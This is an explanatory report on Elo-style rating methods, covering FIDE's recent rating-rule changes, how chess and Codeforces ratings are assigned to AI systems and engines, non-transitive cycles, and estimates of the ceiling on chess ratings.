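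In October 2025 FIDE changed the rule again. It now uses the full rating gap to calculate expected scores for players rated 2650 or above, who by its count are about 70 grandmasters. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said the aim was to prevent "farming", or collecting points from much weaker opponents. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that the change was prompted by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, who had gained nine points in small American tournaments the month before.

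The new rule probably overcorrects. FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 100% for gaps above 735 points, so a player gains nothing by winning and loses 5 points for a draw. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes figures from Sonas showing that players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5% in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. At that rate, a grandmaster just under 2650 who plays 13 such games can expect to gain about 5 points, while one just over 2650 can expect to lose about 5. Sonas suggested a cap of 500 or 600 points instead, which would set the highest expected score at 96% or 98%. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura soon lost 3.4 points under the new rule despite winning a Canadian event with 5.5 out of 6.

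Since December 2024, FIDE has not counted rapid and blitz games toward ratings when the players are 600 or more points apart and either is rated above 2600 (*Table of changes*, 2024). This prevents top players from building up their ratings by repeatedly beating much weaker opponents, but it also discards any information in those games, including upsets.

The main problem at the bottom of the list was that ratings were too spread out, so in March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000. A player rated 1000 rose to 1400, and one rated 1500 rose to 1700. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* puts the number affected at about 350,000. FIDE also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400. Sonas had found in simulations that ratings soon began to spread out again if players could still be rated below 1400. Anyone who falls below 1400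 now becomes unrated, so the list no longer distinguishes between players under that level.

In simulations, the compression removed about two-thirds of the favorites' shortfall. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) fits a model to 7.7 million games from 2016 to 2023 after compressing the players' ratings in a similar way. For two players who average 2000 and are 400 points apart, the model gives the favorite a score of just over 90%, close to the 91% from the Elo formula. The weaker player wins about 4% of the games and draws about 12%, so a heavy favorite's perfect record in chess is more likely to end with a draw than with a loss.

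### Adding a prior

One way to keep ratings finite is to add a prior, an assumption about a player's likely strength before the results come in. FIDE does this for new players by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to their real games.

Suppose a newcomer wins all five games against opponents who average 1600. With the two draws, the score is 6 out of 7 against an average of 1657. FIDE's table converts that score into a gap of 309 points, so the first rating is 1966. Without the draws, the games alone would give no finite estimate. A newcomer who loses all five would come out at 1348, below the 1400 minimum, and remain unrated. (FIDE disregards a score of zero in a player's first event anyway.)

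Statisticians call this idea regularization, and they add a penalty for extreme ratings when they fit the model. The 2014 paper on ranking adjusts the table of wins and losses so that any set of results gives finite ratings.

The cost is that the assumption pulls extreme ratings toward the middle, and for one-sided results it largely determines the answer. This is what happens when an evaluator adds imaginary draws between the two players in a 100-game match:

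| Imaginary draws | Estimated gap after 75–25 | Estimated gap after 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191 | infinite |
| 1 | 189 | 921 |
| 2 | 186 | 802 |
| 10 | 170 | 529 |

Adding one or two imaginary draws as a prior hardly changes the rating gap after a 75–25 result. After 100–0, adding ten draws instead of one lowers the gap by almost 400 points, to below the 607 points that the match itself supports. A published rating for an unbeaten system therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the prior.

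Sonas met a related objection more than a decade before FIDE adopted imaginary draws. He had proposed draws against players rated 1600, and officials thought the number was arbitrary. The current rules use 1800 because that value kept the ratings most stable in simulations.

Butler and Whelan suggest rating each team by the share of games it would win if it played every other team equally often. This share stays finite without a prior. In their four-team example, a and b each get 83%, and c and d each get 17%. The percentages rank the teams, but they flatten at the ends because they must stay between 0% and 100%, and they change when the set of teams changes.

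### Using a ladder of opponents

Evaluators can also measure a large gap in steps. If A is too strong for C, both can play B, whose strength is in between, and the two smaller gaps add up to the large one. The levels of the Dragon chess engine form a ladder of this kind.

Errors add up along with the gaps. Suppose the true gap is 800 points and there are 100 games to divide equally among the steps:

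| Steps | Size of each step | Standard error of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 175 |
| 2 | 400 | 121 |
| 4 | 200 | 163 |
| 8 | 100 | 290 |

For a fixed number of games, one intermediate opponent makes the estimate considerably more accurate, but seven make it less accurate than playing the match directly. Each small step is informative, but it gets few games, and there are more errors to combine. The error is smallest with steps of about 420 points, where the stronger player scores around 92%. Shorter steps make sense if the evaluator also needs ratings for the players in between, or can run many more games.

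Playing more games does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If the true gap between consecutive Dragon levels were 110 points instead of 125, the estimated distance from level 1 to level 10 would be 135 points too large, however many games the evaluator ran. A ladder also relies on gaps adding up from one opponent to the next. Bertrand and colleagues show that this can fail even in transitive games.

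### Matching equal players

Each game gives the most information when the players are evenly matched, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. An evaluator who already has opponents with reliable ratings can therefore rate a new system most efficiently by finding those near its level and playing most of the games against them.

Choosing opponents close to a system's strength requires already having a rough idea of that strength. Kolasani and colleagues used a player that moves at random as a cheap first test, then tested only the more promising models against a chess engine. They played o3, on its low setting, against the engine's levels 1 to 5 and level 10, which are rated from about 250 to 1375. Games against the levels closest to o3's final rating of 758 gave the most information about that rating. Each game against level 10 gave about a tenth as much information as a game against an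 equal.

The strongest system in a group can't be matched with an equal, because every opponent is weaker. If it wins nearly every game, its rating will stay imprecise until a stronger opponent appears. The weakest system's rating will also stay imprecise if every available opponent beats it.

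## Whether a rating carries over from one group of opponents to another

A rating best predicts results against opponents like those the player faced to earn it. This matters for AI because developers want to compare their systems with people, but most AI systems play few games against people. To make that comparison, an evaluator can have the system play humans, match it against engines whose ratings against humans are already known, or score it on contests that humans have entered.

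### Playing against humans

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes a neural network that plays chess without searching through the moves that might follow. For each legal move, the network estimates the chance of winning that the chess engine Stockfish 16 would give it, then plays the move with the highest estimate.

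The program played on Lichess, a free website where people and bots play rated games. When it accepted all opponents, more than 95% of its games were against bots, and its rating was 2299 after 228 games. When it accepted only humans, its rating was 2895 after 174 games. If two players on the same scale were 596 points apart, the higher-rated player would have an expected score of 97% against the other.

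Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People tend to resign hopeless positions, but bots play on, and the program had trouble finishing games it was winning. It sorts its estimates of the chance of winning into 128 bins, so several winning moves could all land in the top bin, and it might switch between plans until it drew or blundered. To reduce this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the program rated its top five moves above 99%. The program also made occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably than people do.

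Humans and bots also rarely play each other, so few games tie their ratings to a common zero, and the bots as a group could be underrated by hundreds of points. If that were the full explanation, other programs that played both groups would show a similar difference between their ratings against each. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't check this because their largest model was the only one they had time to test against humans alone.

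A bot's rating also depends on which humans it plays. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* argues that people who challenge strong bots probably differ from ordinary players. It adds that a Lichess rating of 2300 could correspond to a FIDE rating of only about 2000.

A change of opponents can even reverse the order of two players. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their own models and several engines, where Leela Chess Zero rated 147 points above a version of Stockfish that spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. On Lichess, mostly against bots, Leela rated 93 points below that version. But the change of opponents may not explain the whole reversal, because Leela played only 44 games on Lichess and Stockfish 30, and Stockfish ran on different hardware in the two settings.

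### Playing engines with known human ratings

An evaluator can easily run thousands of games against engines. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained a version of Meta's language model Llama on chess positions and had it play 1,000 games against each of 11 levels of Stockfish. They estimated its rating at 2630 and called its play grandmaster-level, although the estimate involved no games against humans.

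With 11,000 games, luck hardly affects such an estimate. Its weakness is that it assumes the model would do as well against a human as against an engine with the same rating. Engines at reduced strength do not necessarily play like weaker people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites earlier work which found that Stockfish imitated weak human players poorly even when it searched only a few moves ahead.

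Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where AI models play each other, published its first chess ratings in August 2025. The models received the position as text and had no tools and no check that their moves were legal. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports more than 40 games for each pair of models, while Google had announced more than a hundred. These games determine the rating gaps between the models, but placing the models on a human scale requires a further step. Kaggle estimated human-scale ratings of 1686 for OpenAI's o3 and 1395 for xAI's Grok 4, but Chessdom does not give the method.

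ChessBenchLLM's public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers newer models and explains its scale. Its highest-rated language model is Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, at 2243 on the medium reasoning setting. That rating comes from only 13 games and has a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra, on high reasoning, is rated 1996 from 61 games.

ChessBenchLLM ties its scale to Lichess with engines that have played thousands of games there. Two are versions of Maia, a neural network trained to play like humans of a particular strength, with fixed ratings of 1628 and 1816. A stronger engine, Eubos, has a fixed rating of 2357. A program that moves at random is rated 400 because that is the lowest rating Lichess allows.

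No fixed engine is rated between the random player, at 400, and the weaker Maia, at 1628. A model rated 1000 should score about 97% against the first and 3% against the second, and such one-sided results give little information about its exact strength. Its rating therefore depends heavily on games against other language models, whose own ratings are uncertain.

Several language models now have chess ratings from more than one source, and the numbers often disagree:

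| Model | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1686 | Kaggle, human-scale estimate |
| o3 | 1334 | ChessBenchLLM |
| o3, low reasoning | 758 | Kolasani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 1587 | ChessBenchLLM |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1755 | Ruoss and colleagues, mostly against bots |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | ChessBenchLLM |

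Chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences in ratings. For example, ChessBenchLLM's 95% interval for o3 runs from 1079 to 1589, well below Kaggle's estimate. But the evaluators used different prompts, reasoning settings and rules for illegal moves, as well as different opponents. ChessBenchLLM allows a model one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. A language model's chess rating therefore depends on the test setup as well as the model.

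ChessBenchLLM predicts that language models would do worse against humans than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. But the program on Lichess did much better against humans than against bots, so the error could go in either direction.

### Scoring an AI on human contests

Some contests have many participants at once instead of two players. Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, ranks everyone by how many problems they solve and how quickly. Its rating formula treats the contest as a set of two-player games, in which each participant "beats" everyone who finishes lower. For a participant with rating R, the expected rank is

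expected rank = 1 + Σ 1/(1 + 10^((R − R_i)/400))

Each term in the sum is the chance that another participant, with rating R_i, finishes ahead. To rate an AI system, developers usually give it problems from past contests and work out where its score would have placed it. They can then find the rating at which the expected rank equals that place.

Suppose an AI comes tenth in a contest with 100 humans, all rated 2000. Nine humans finished ahead of it, so each of the 100 had roughly a 9% chance of beating it, which puts the AI about 400 points above them. Second place would put it about 800 points above them. First place would give no finite rating, as with a perfect score in chess.

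OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of about 2700 for o3 when it announced the model in December 2024. In February 2026 Google reported 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. In 2024 Gennady Korotkevich, who competes as "tourist", became the first person to pass 4000. Under the rating formula, someone rated 4000 would finish ahead of a system rated 3455 about 96% of the time. Both AI results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so current systems may well do better.

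This method compares the AI with people on the same problems, so it doesn't need a separate pool of bots. But a person and an AI with the same rating may have different strengths. Codeforces gives fewer points for a problem as time passes, so a model that writes code within minutes can make up for failing a hard problem by solving the easier ones early. Its rating might then poorly predict how it would do in a contest with only hard problems.

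### When strengths do not add up

A player's ratings against two groups of opponents can disagree even when the setup is identical and there are enough games to remove the effect of luck. One cause is that the Elo formula requires the log-odds of winning to add up, so that A's log-odds against C equal A's against B plus B's against C. This may not hold even in a transitive game.

In the three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 wins 55% of games against each of the others, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of 35 points, and 95% to a lead of 512. Player 1 should therefore be 35 + 512 = 547 points ahead of player 3 and win 96% of their games, but actually wins 55%.

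No set of ratings can match all three results. If every pair plays equally often, the best fit puts player 2 first, 77 points above player 1 and 232 above player 3:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 55% | 39% |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 55% | 71% |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 95% | 79% |

The ratings would be different if some of the pairs never met:

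| Schedule | Player 1's lead over player 2 | Player 2's lead over player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs play equally often | −77 | 232 |
| Players 2 and 3 never meet | 35 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 never meet | 35 | 512 |
| Players 1 and 2 never meet | −477 | 512 |

The players' skills are the same in every row, but player 1 can be rated 35 points above player 2 or 477 points below, depending only on who plays whom. To prove that ratings can depend on the schedule, Hamilton and colleagues use cases like those in the last three rows, where only one chain of games connects any two players.

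This matters for AI leaderboards because the pool of opponents keeps changing. If a company adds ten models that player 2 beats easily, player 2's rating can rise relative to player 1's even though neither player has changed. Many gaming sites also match players who have similar ratings, so ratings affect who plays whom, which in turn affects the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues use their result to explain an earlier finding that ratings may never settle under this kind of matching.

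### Where cycles are most common

A cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, is a more serious problem for ratings. If one player always picks rock, another always picks paper and a third always picks scissors, and each pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts an even game for every pair, although the same player in each pair always wins.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have a shape like a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the number of cycles. There are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to nearly everyone. In between, many styles can be about equally strong overall while doing well against some styles and badly against others.

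To test the idea, the researchers created about 1,000 players for each of several games. The players were search programs that looked different distances ahead, with random variation so that programs of similar strength would behave differently. Some were designed to lose, to fill the bottom of the skill range. For StarCraft II, a strategy video game, the researchers used agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

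They then sorted the players into groups using Nash clustering. A Nash equilibrium in a two-player contest is a mix of players that no single player can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, it is an equal mix of the three choices. The players in the equilibrium mix form the first group. The method removes them, finds the equilibrium among those left, and repeats until nobody remains. A large group means many players of similar strength counter one another.

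In all nine real games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3-by-3 board, the groups were largest at medium strength and smaller toward both ends. Some games invented for research did not follow this pattern. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as play got stronger.

The paper also proves that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player spends its early moves placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes its identity. Once both players have read each other's code, a list fixed in advance determines which one deliberately loses. The list can specify any set of winners and losers, including an enormous cycle. Nobody would play Go like this, so although the rules allow such a cycle, we can't infer from the proof how often cycles arise in practice.

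Human games provide similar evidence. Sanjaya and colleagues used more than a billion chess games from Lichess and another chess site to measure cycles at each rating level, both with Nash clustering and by counting sets of three in which each beats the next. Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are. The researchers suggest that cycles make it harder for people at this level to improve, but the overlap alone doesn't show that one causes the other. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

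The pattern may not be so uniform across games. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) compared the same games differently. In the AlphaStar data, the number of cycles a strategy took part in was strongly correlated with its strength, unlike in games such as Hex.

### When a much weaker player beats a superhuman one

A rating at the top of the scale may not carry over to new opponents, even though the spinning-top result implies that cycles are rarer there. In Go, researchers trained programs solely to beat a leading program that was far stronger than any human. These attackers learned to set up a circular group of stones that the leading program misjudged, and they won most of their games against it. Yet they were poor at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat them. The results form a cycle in which the leading program beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attackers,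 and the attackers beat the leading program.

A rating based on ordinary games would not have predicted these losses. The search programs in the spinning-top study played to win or lose in general, and none had trained to find one particular opponent's mistakes. A rating measures how well a system does on average against the opponents in its pool, not how it would do against someone who has studied it to find a weakness.

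Later researchers tried to fix the problem by training Go programs on the attack, running repeated rounds of attack and defense, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the resulting programs could withstand the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat each of them. The same concern applies to the chess program on Lichess, which nearly always plays the same move in the same position. Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that opponents would find a weakness by playing it repeatedly.

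### Using more than one number per player

One response is to give each player extra numbers that describe style. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, keeps an ordinary rating r and adds pairs of numbers, u and v, to describe cycles. With one such pair, and r in units of about 174 Elo points, the log-odds that player i beats player j are

r_i − r_j + (u_i v_j − v_i u_j)

The part in brackets can be positive for rock against scissors, scissors against paper, and paper against rock, which is impossible if each player has only a single rating.

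Bertrand and colleagues propose a simpler version, the disc rating, which drops r and keeps only the part in brackets. They prove that one pair of numbers per player always describes either a fully transitive game or a fully cyclic one, apart from borderline cases. In a transitive game the formula can be rewritten as

log-odds = v_i v_j (s_i − s_j)

Here s, which is u divided by v, measures strength, and v measures consistency. A player with a high v reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones, while a player with a low v gets results closer to 50% against everybody. If all players are equally consistent, the formula reduces to ordinary Elo.

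The following values reproduce all three results in the example that Elo got wrong:

| | Strength (s) | Consistency (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1.21 |

Player 1 now correctly ranks first in strength, and its low consistency explains why it wins only 55% of the time even against player 3. Two numbers per player are enough to fit any three results of this kind, so the perfect fit isn't evidence for the method. A proper test would check how well the method predicts results that weren't used to fit it.

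### Rating players against an equilibrium

Other methods keep a single number but change which opponents count. An equilibrium-based rating measures how well each player does against the Nash equilibrium mix instead of the whole pool.

Rating players against an equilibrium mix of opponents makes the rating less sensitive to duplicates. Suppose an evaluator adds a second rock player to a rock-paper-scissors tournament. Paper now has two opponents it always beats, so it gets the highest Elo rating, even though paper itself has not changed. In the equilibrium mix, the two rocks share rock's third, and all four players score 50% against the mix. A company could not raise a model's equilibrium rating by entering many copies of an opponent that the model beats.

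Game Arena's leaderboard for Werewolf uses what it calls an Equilibrium Rating. Werewolf is a team game in which each model has to play both as a villager, trying to find out who is lying, and as a werewolf, trying to deceive the villagers. According to Kelly, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard and also held the top two places in Werewolf.

Equilibrium ratings can also hide large differences. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, player 1 beats both of the others, so the equilibrium consists of player 1 alone. Players 2 and 3 would tie because each scores 45% against player 1, although player 2 wins 95% of the games between them. Nash clustering avoids this tie by removing player 1 and comparing the other two again, but it only ranks players and doesn't predict win rates. Bertrand and colleagues also point out that finding an equilibrium can take an impractical amount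 of computation when a game has more than two players. The α-rank method is easier to compute in such cases.

### How often one number is enough

An ordinary rating is still hard to beat when the game is close to what Elo assumes. Bertrand and colleagues tested this with artificial games that ranged from a pure Elo game to a purely cyclic one. They hid 20% of the win rates, fitted each model to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. The table shows the typical error (the square root of their mean squared error) in percentage points:

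| Share of Elo in the game | Elo | Disc rating, two numbers per player | Disc rating, four numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A second number per player helped little unless the game was mostly cyclic. Four numbers per player helped much more in the mixed games, because two could describe the Elo part and the other two could describe the cycles.

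Across the games from the spinning-top study, the disc rating predicted hidden results better than Elo on average, and better than mElo while using fewer numbers per player. The largest gains came in games known for cycles, such as Blotto and a simplified form of poker. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, extra numbers per player did not improve the predictions, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why. When the results were random, the extra numbers made predictions worse by fitting noise.

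They also looked at human players, using 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, chess was fully transitive according to the disc rating. StarCraft II was also largely transitive but less clearly so, even among pairs with more than 200 games. A single ranking therefore seems to describe who beats whom quite well among strong human chess players, though the exact win rates may still differ from Elo's predictions.

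The AI leaderboards in this section have far fewer games per pair. Kaggle's chess list had a little over 40 games per pair, and ChessBenchLLM has rated some models from a single game. With so little data, a more complex rating model could easily fit chance results as differences in playing style.

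## The lowest and highest ratings a game allows

The game partly determines how far apart two players' ratings can be. Tic-tac-toe allows only small differences in skill, while Go allows dozens of skill levels.

### The range of a game

In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) define a game's range, which they call "playing-level complexity", as the rating of its strongest player minus the rating of a naive one.

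They also use an older measure called depth, which is the number of players in the longest possible chain where each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so every extra 70 points of range adds a player to the chain. They give these estimates:

| Game | Depth |
|---|---|
| Go | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
| Chinese chess | 14 |
| Checkers | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
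| Poker | 1 or 2 |

The best player in a chain of four backgammon players should beat the worst about 77% of the time, while in a chain of 40 Go players the odds would be about 7 million to 1 in the best player's favor.

The estimates come from several people, who probably used different step sizes. For example, Cauwet and colleagues give Go on a 9-by-9 board a range of about 2,200 points and a depth of 14 steps, but 2,200 points is enough for 31 steps if the stronger player wins 60% of the time at each step. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, counts 11 steps of 200 points in chess from an adult beginner, rated about 600, to the human champion. He puts the best computers another four steps higher, for a total range of about 3,000 points.

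Backgammon and poker have narrow rating ranges because luck decides many games. Longer contests widen the range. A player who wins 60% of single games should win about 85% of 25-game matches, which increases the rating gap from 70 points to almost 300.

A larger board can also widen the range of ratings. Cauwet and colleagues ran a program for Chinese Dark Chess, a game with hidden pieces, at six strengths. The gap between the weakest and strongest was 271 points on the usual 4-by-8 board and 324 on an 8-by-8 board.

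All these figures depend on who counts as a player. A contest that the older person always wins would be extremely deep, but it would involve no skill. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth is meaningless unless the set of players is restricted.

### Why perfect play creates a ceiling

A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result they can force, and nobody can play better than that, whether the game is tic-tac-toe or chess. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe it does in chess, two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game.

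Suppose A plays B many times, wins 2% of the games, draws 98% and never loses. A's score is 51%, and the rating gap is

−400 × log10(1/0.51 − 1) ≈ 7 points

A won every game that had a winner, but is only 7 points ahead. Unlike the gap after a 100–0 match, this one can be measured fairly precisely, with a standard error of about 1.5 points after 1,000 such games. The rating correctly predicts that A will score 51%, which is the most A can score in this game.

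The more often two players draw, the smaller the gap between them can be, even if the stronger one wins all the other games:

| Share of draws | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 80% | 70 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 98% | 7 |

However, perfect play does not guarantee the highest rating in a pool. A perfect player never throws away a win or a draw, but a drawn position may offer several moves that keep the draw. A perfect player who chooses moves that make the draw hard for weaker opponents to hold would have a higher rating than one who allows them easy draws.

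### Estimates of the chess ceiling

In the Hex experiments, Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero. Nobody knows how to play chess perfectly, so researchers can only estimate the rating of perfect chess indirectly.

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), a co-founder of ChessBase, puts the ceiling at about 4000. He argues that chess is a draw and that a player of about that strength can steer any game to one. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling should be at 4000, and the article has no data to support that figure. A reader replied that he had estimated 3800 around 2010 and now thought 3700 might be closer. He had extrapolated from how draws became more common as engines got stronger and had more time to think. His method at least uses evidence, but it assumes that the trend continues unchanged beyond the engines he had data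 on.

In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes for a University at Buffalo seminar, Regan calls a player "top-class" if it would score at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, including a perfect one. A 25% score corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points, which Regan rounds to 200. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than 200 points above it, so the ceiling is no higher than the 3800s.

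This argument puts a limit on the gap between Stockfish and perfect play, so it doesn't depend on where a rating list's zero is set. Its weak point is the assumption that Stockfish would score 25% against anyone. Regan thinks this is plausible if the engine has plenty of time and varies its moves a little. Without that variation, an opponent who knew the engine well could steer toward positions it misplays. The Go programs that lost to specially trained attackers show this risk is real.

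Regan has also tried to work out the ceiling from the quality of players' moves. He uses an engine to measure how often players choose its preferred move and how large their errors are on average. Both measures change roughly in a straight line with rating, so he extended the lines to see what rating would go with perfect scores:

| Standard of perfection | Rating it implies |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the engine's first choice | above 5000 |
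| No errors, classical games from July to December 2024 | 3193 |
| No errors, classical games from January 2025, using a curve | about 3500 |
| No errors, blitz games on Chess.com | above 4600 |

The results are too far apart to settle the question. The highest figure sets an unrealistic standard because, as Regan notes, two leading engines prefer different moves in roughly a quarter of positions. Engines already have ratings above the lowest figure. Regan suggests the blitz figure may correspond to about 3800 once adjusted for faster play and Chess.com's higher ratings.

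The main limitation is the strength of the engine used to evaluate the moves. In the mode Regan used, it played at about 3100 to 3200, so its evaluations can't reliably show which of two stronger players made fewer errors. He warns that any estimate above 3100 from these data needs other supporting evidence.

### What current engines score

Some engines already have ratings above 4000 at Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) is a volunteer project that runs games between engines. Two weeks after Friedel's article, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) listed 16 such engines. Reckless led with 4101, and Stockfish 18 had 4093.

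This doesn't disprove Friedel's claim, because the number depends on the list. On CCRL's list for Chess324, another variant with shuffled pieces, Stockfish 18 is rated only 3829, which is 264 points lower. The engine Dragon 3.3 is also exactly 264 points lower there, so Stockfish leads it by 95 points on both lists. For these two engines, the lists differ only in where they set the zero point of the scale. A claim that no player will ever pass 4000 can't be tested unless it specifies a list.

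On CCRL's list for ordinary chess at blitz speed, an earlier version, Stockfish 17.1, had a rating of 3792 in May 2026. CCRL (2026) reports that 45.9% of the list's 1.96 million games were draws, but the list includes thousands of programs of very different strengths. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, top engines often draw nearly 100% of their games against each other when they start from the normal position and have a long time to think.

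The endgame is the only part of chess where perfect play is known. Computer-generated tables give the correct result of every position with up to six pieces, including the kings. In tests reported in *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish wiki, these tables added about 15 Elo points to Stockfish 6 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. The newer engine was already close to perfect in this part of the game, though it may still make mistakes earlier, when there are more pieces.

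### Starting from unbalanced positions

Engine testers reduce draws by starting games from openings that give White a clear advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colors. They finish level if White's advantage is too small, because both games are drawn, or too large, because each engine wins once as White. The best openings are near the border between a draw and a win, where the stronger engine may win as White and then hold a draw as Black.

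Stefan Pohl, who tests engines and publishes collections of unbalanced openings, reports in *UHO 2022 Openings released* that classical openings led to 90% draws and a gap of 26 points. With his unbalanced openings, draws fell to around 57% and the gap rose to more than 90 points.

Openings that are too imbalanced also hide differences in strength. Pohl advises testers to switch to milder openings if draws fall below 45%, because too many pairs of games will end with one win for each side. A user on the software site GitHub describes this problem in one set of openings in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*. He had Stockfish play 1,000 games against a copy of itself that could search only half as many positions. The full version won 416, lost 122 and drew 462, a lead of about 105 points. All or nearly all of the losses probably came from openings where White wins whichever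 version plays it, which would be about a quarter of the 500 openings. Without those openings, the gap would be about 143 points.

The choice of openings affects how much progress engines appear to make. The Stockfish project reported that version 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17. In SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's tournament, the openings left both versions drawing almost three-quarters of their games, and the difference was 3 points. A third tester, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, put version 18 ahead of version 17.1 by 28 points. The tests also differed in opponents and playing speed, so openings may not explain all of the disagreement.

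The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also uses unbalanced openings. In its 2025 final, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws, a gap of about 53 rating points (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). In 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41, a gap of about 63 points (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). It was Stockfish's 12th title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Many of the wins in these finals came from the advantage that the organizers gave to White. In a normal match, 57 decisive games out of 100, as in the 2025 final, would suggest that both engines often make serious mistakes.

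### Whether unbalanced openings measure the same skill

Some testers object to these openings. One argues in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* that White's advantage skews the results, and that the positions rarely occur in human games. The objection about skew is weak, because both engines get the advantage once. The objection about rarity is stronger, because part of chess skill is avoiding bad positions, and an engine can't show that skill if someone else has chosen the opening. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that the engines in that TCEC final had almost no freedom to choose their openings. The ratings therefore measure how well an engine wins or defends difficult positions, which is related but not identical to its strength in normal games.

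Larry Kaufman, who worked on the Komodo engine, describes a practical problem with shared rating lists in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021). If some testers use unbalanced openings and others use normal ones, a top engine's rating will depend on how many of its games used each kind. Playing more unbalanced games would raise the rating even if the engine had not changed.

Another option is to leave out draws and rate players only on wins and losses. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Kaufman calls this "WILO" and says it keeps rating gaps from shrinking when engines have longer to think. But it can exaggerate the gaps. A player who won 2% of games and drew the other 98% would be rated infinitely far above the opponent.

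Counting pairs of games has a similar effect. Stockfish reports that version 19, which CCRL began testing in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses. If only pairs with a winner count, a ratio of 3 to 1 corresponds to a gap of 191 points. Both figures describe the same improvement, so a gap near the ceiling means little unless the evaluator explains how it was calculated.

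### Time limits and handicaps

Evaluators can also give the players less time to think. The Chess Programming Wiki cites statistics from two engine-testing groups showing that draws become more common as games get longer. Shorter games therefore make differences in skill easier to see. But they also reward quick decisions, and the engine that plays best with one second per move might not be the best with several minutes.

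If only the stronger player has less time, the size of the handicap can measure the gap between the players. In 2020 the Stockfish project estimated, rather than showed in a match, that version 11 running on an ordinary computer could match the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's time.

The stronger player can also start without one of its pieces. *‘AI chess’ directory* lists a 2020 report that a human player, Smerdon, beat the Komodo engine 5–1 with "knight odds", meaning that Komodo started each game without one of its knights. With a handicap like this, both sides can win games in a contest that would otherwise be completely one-sided.

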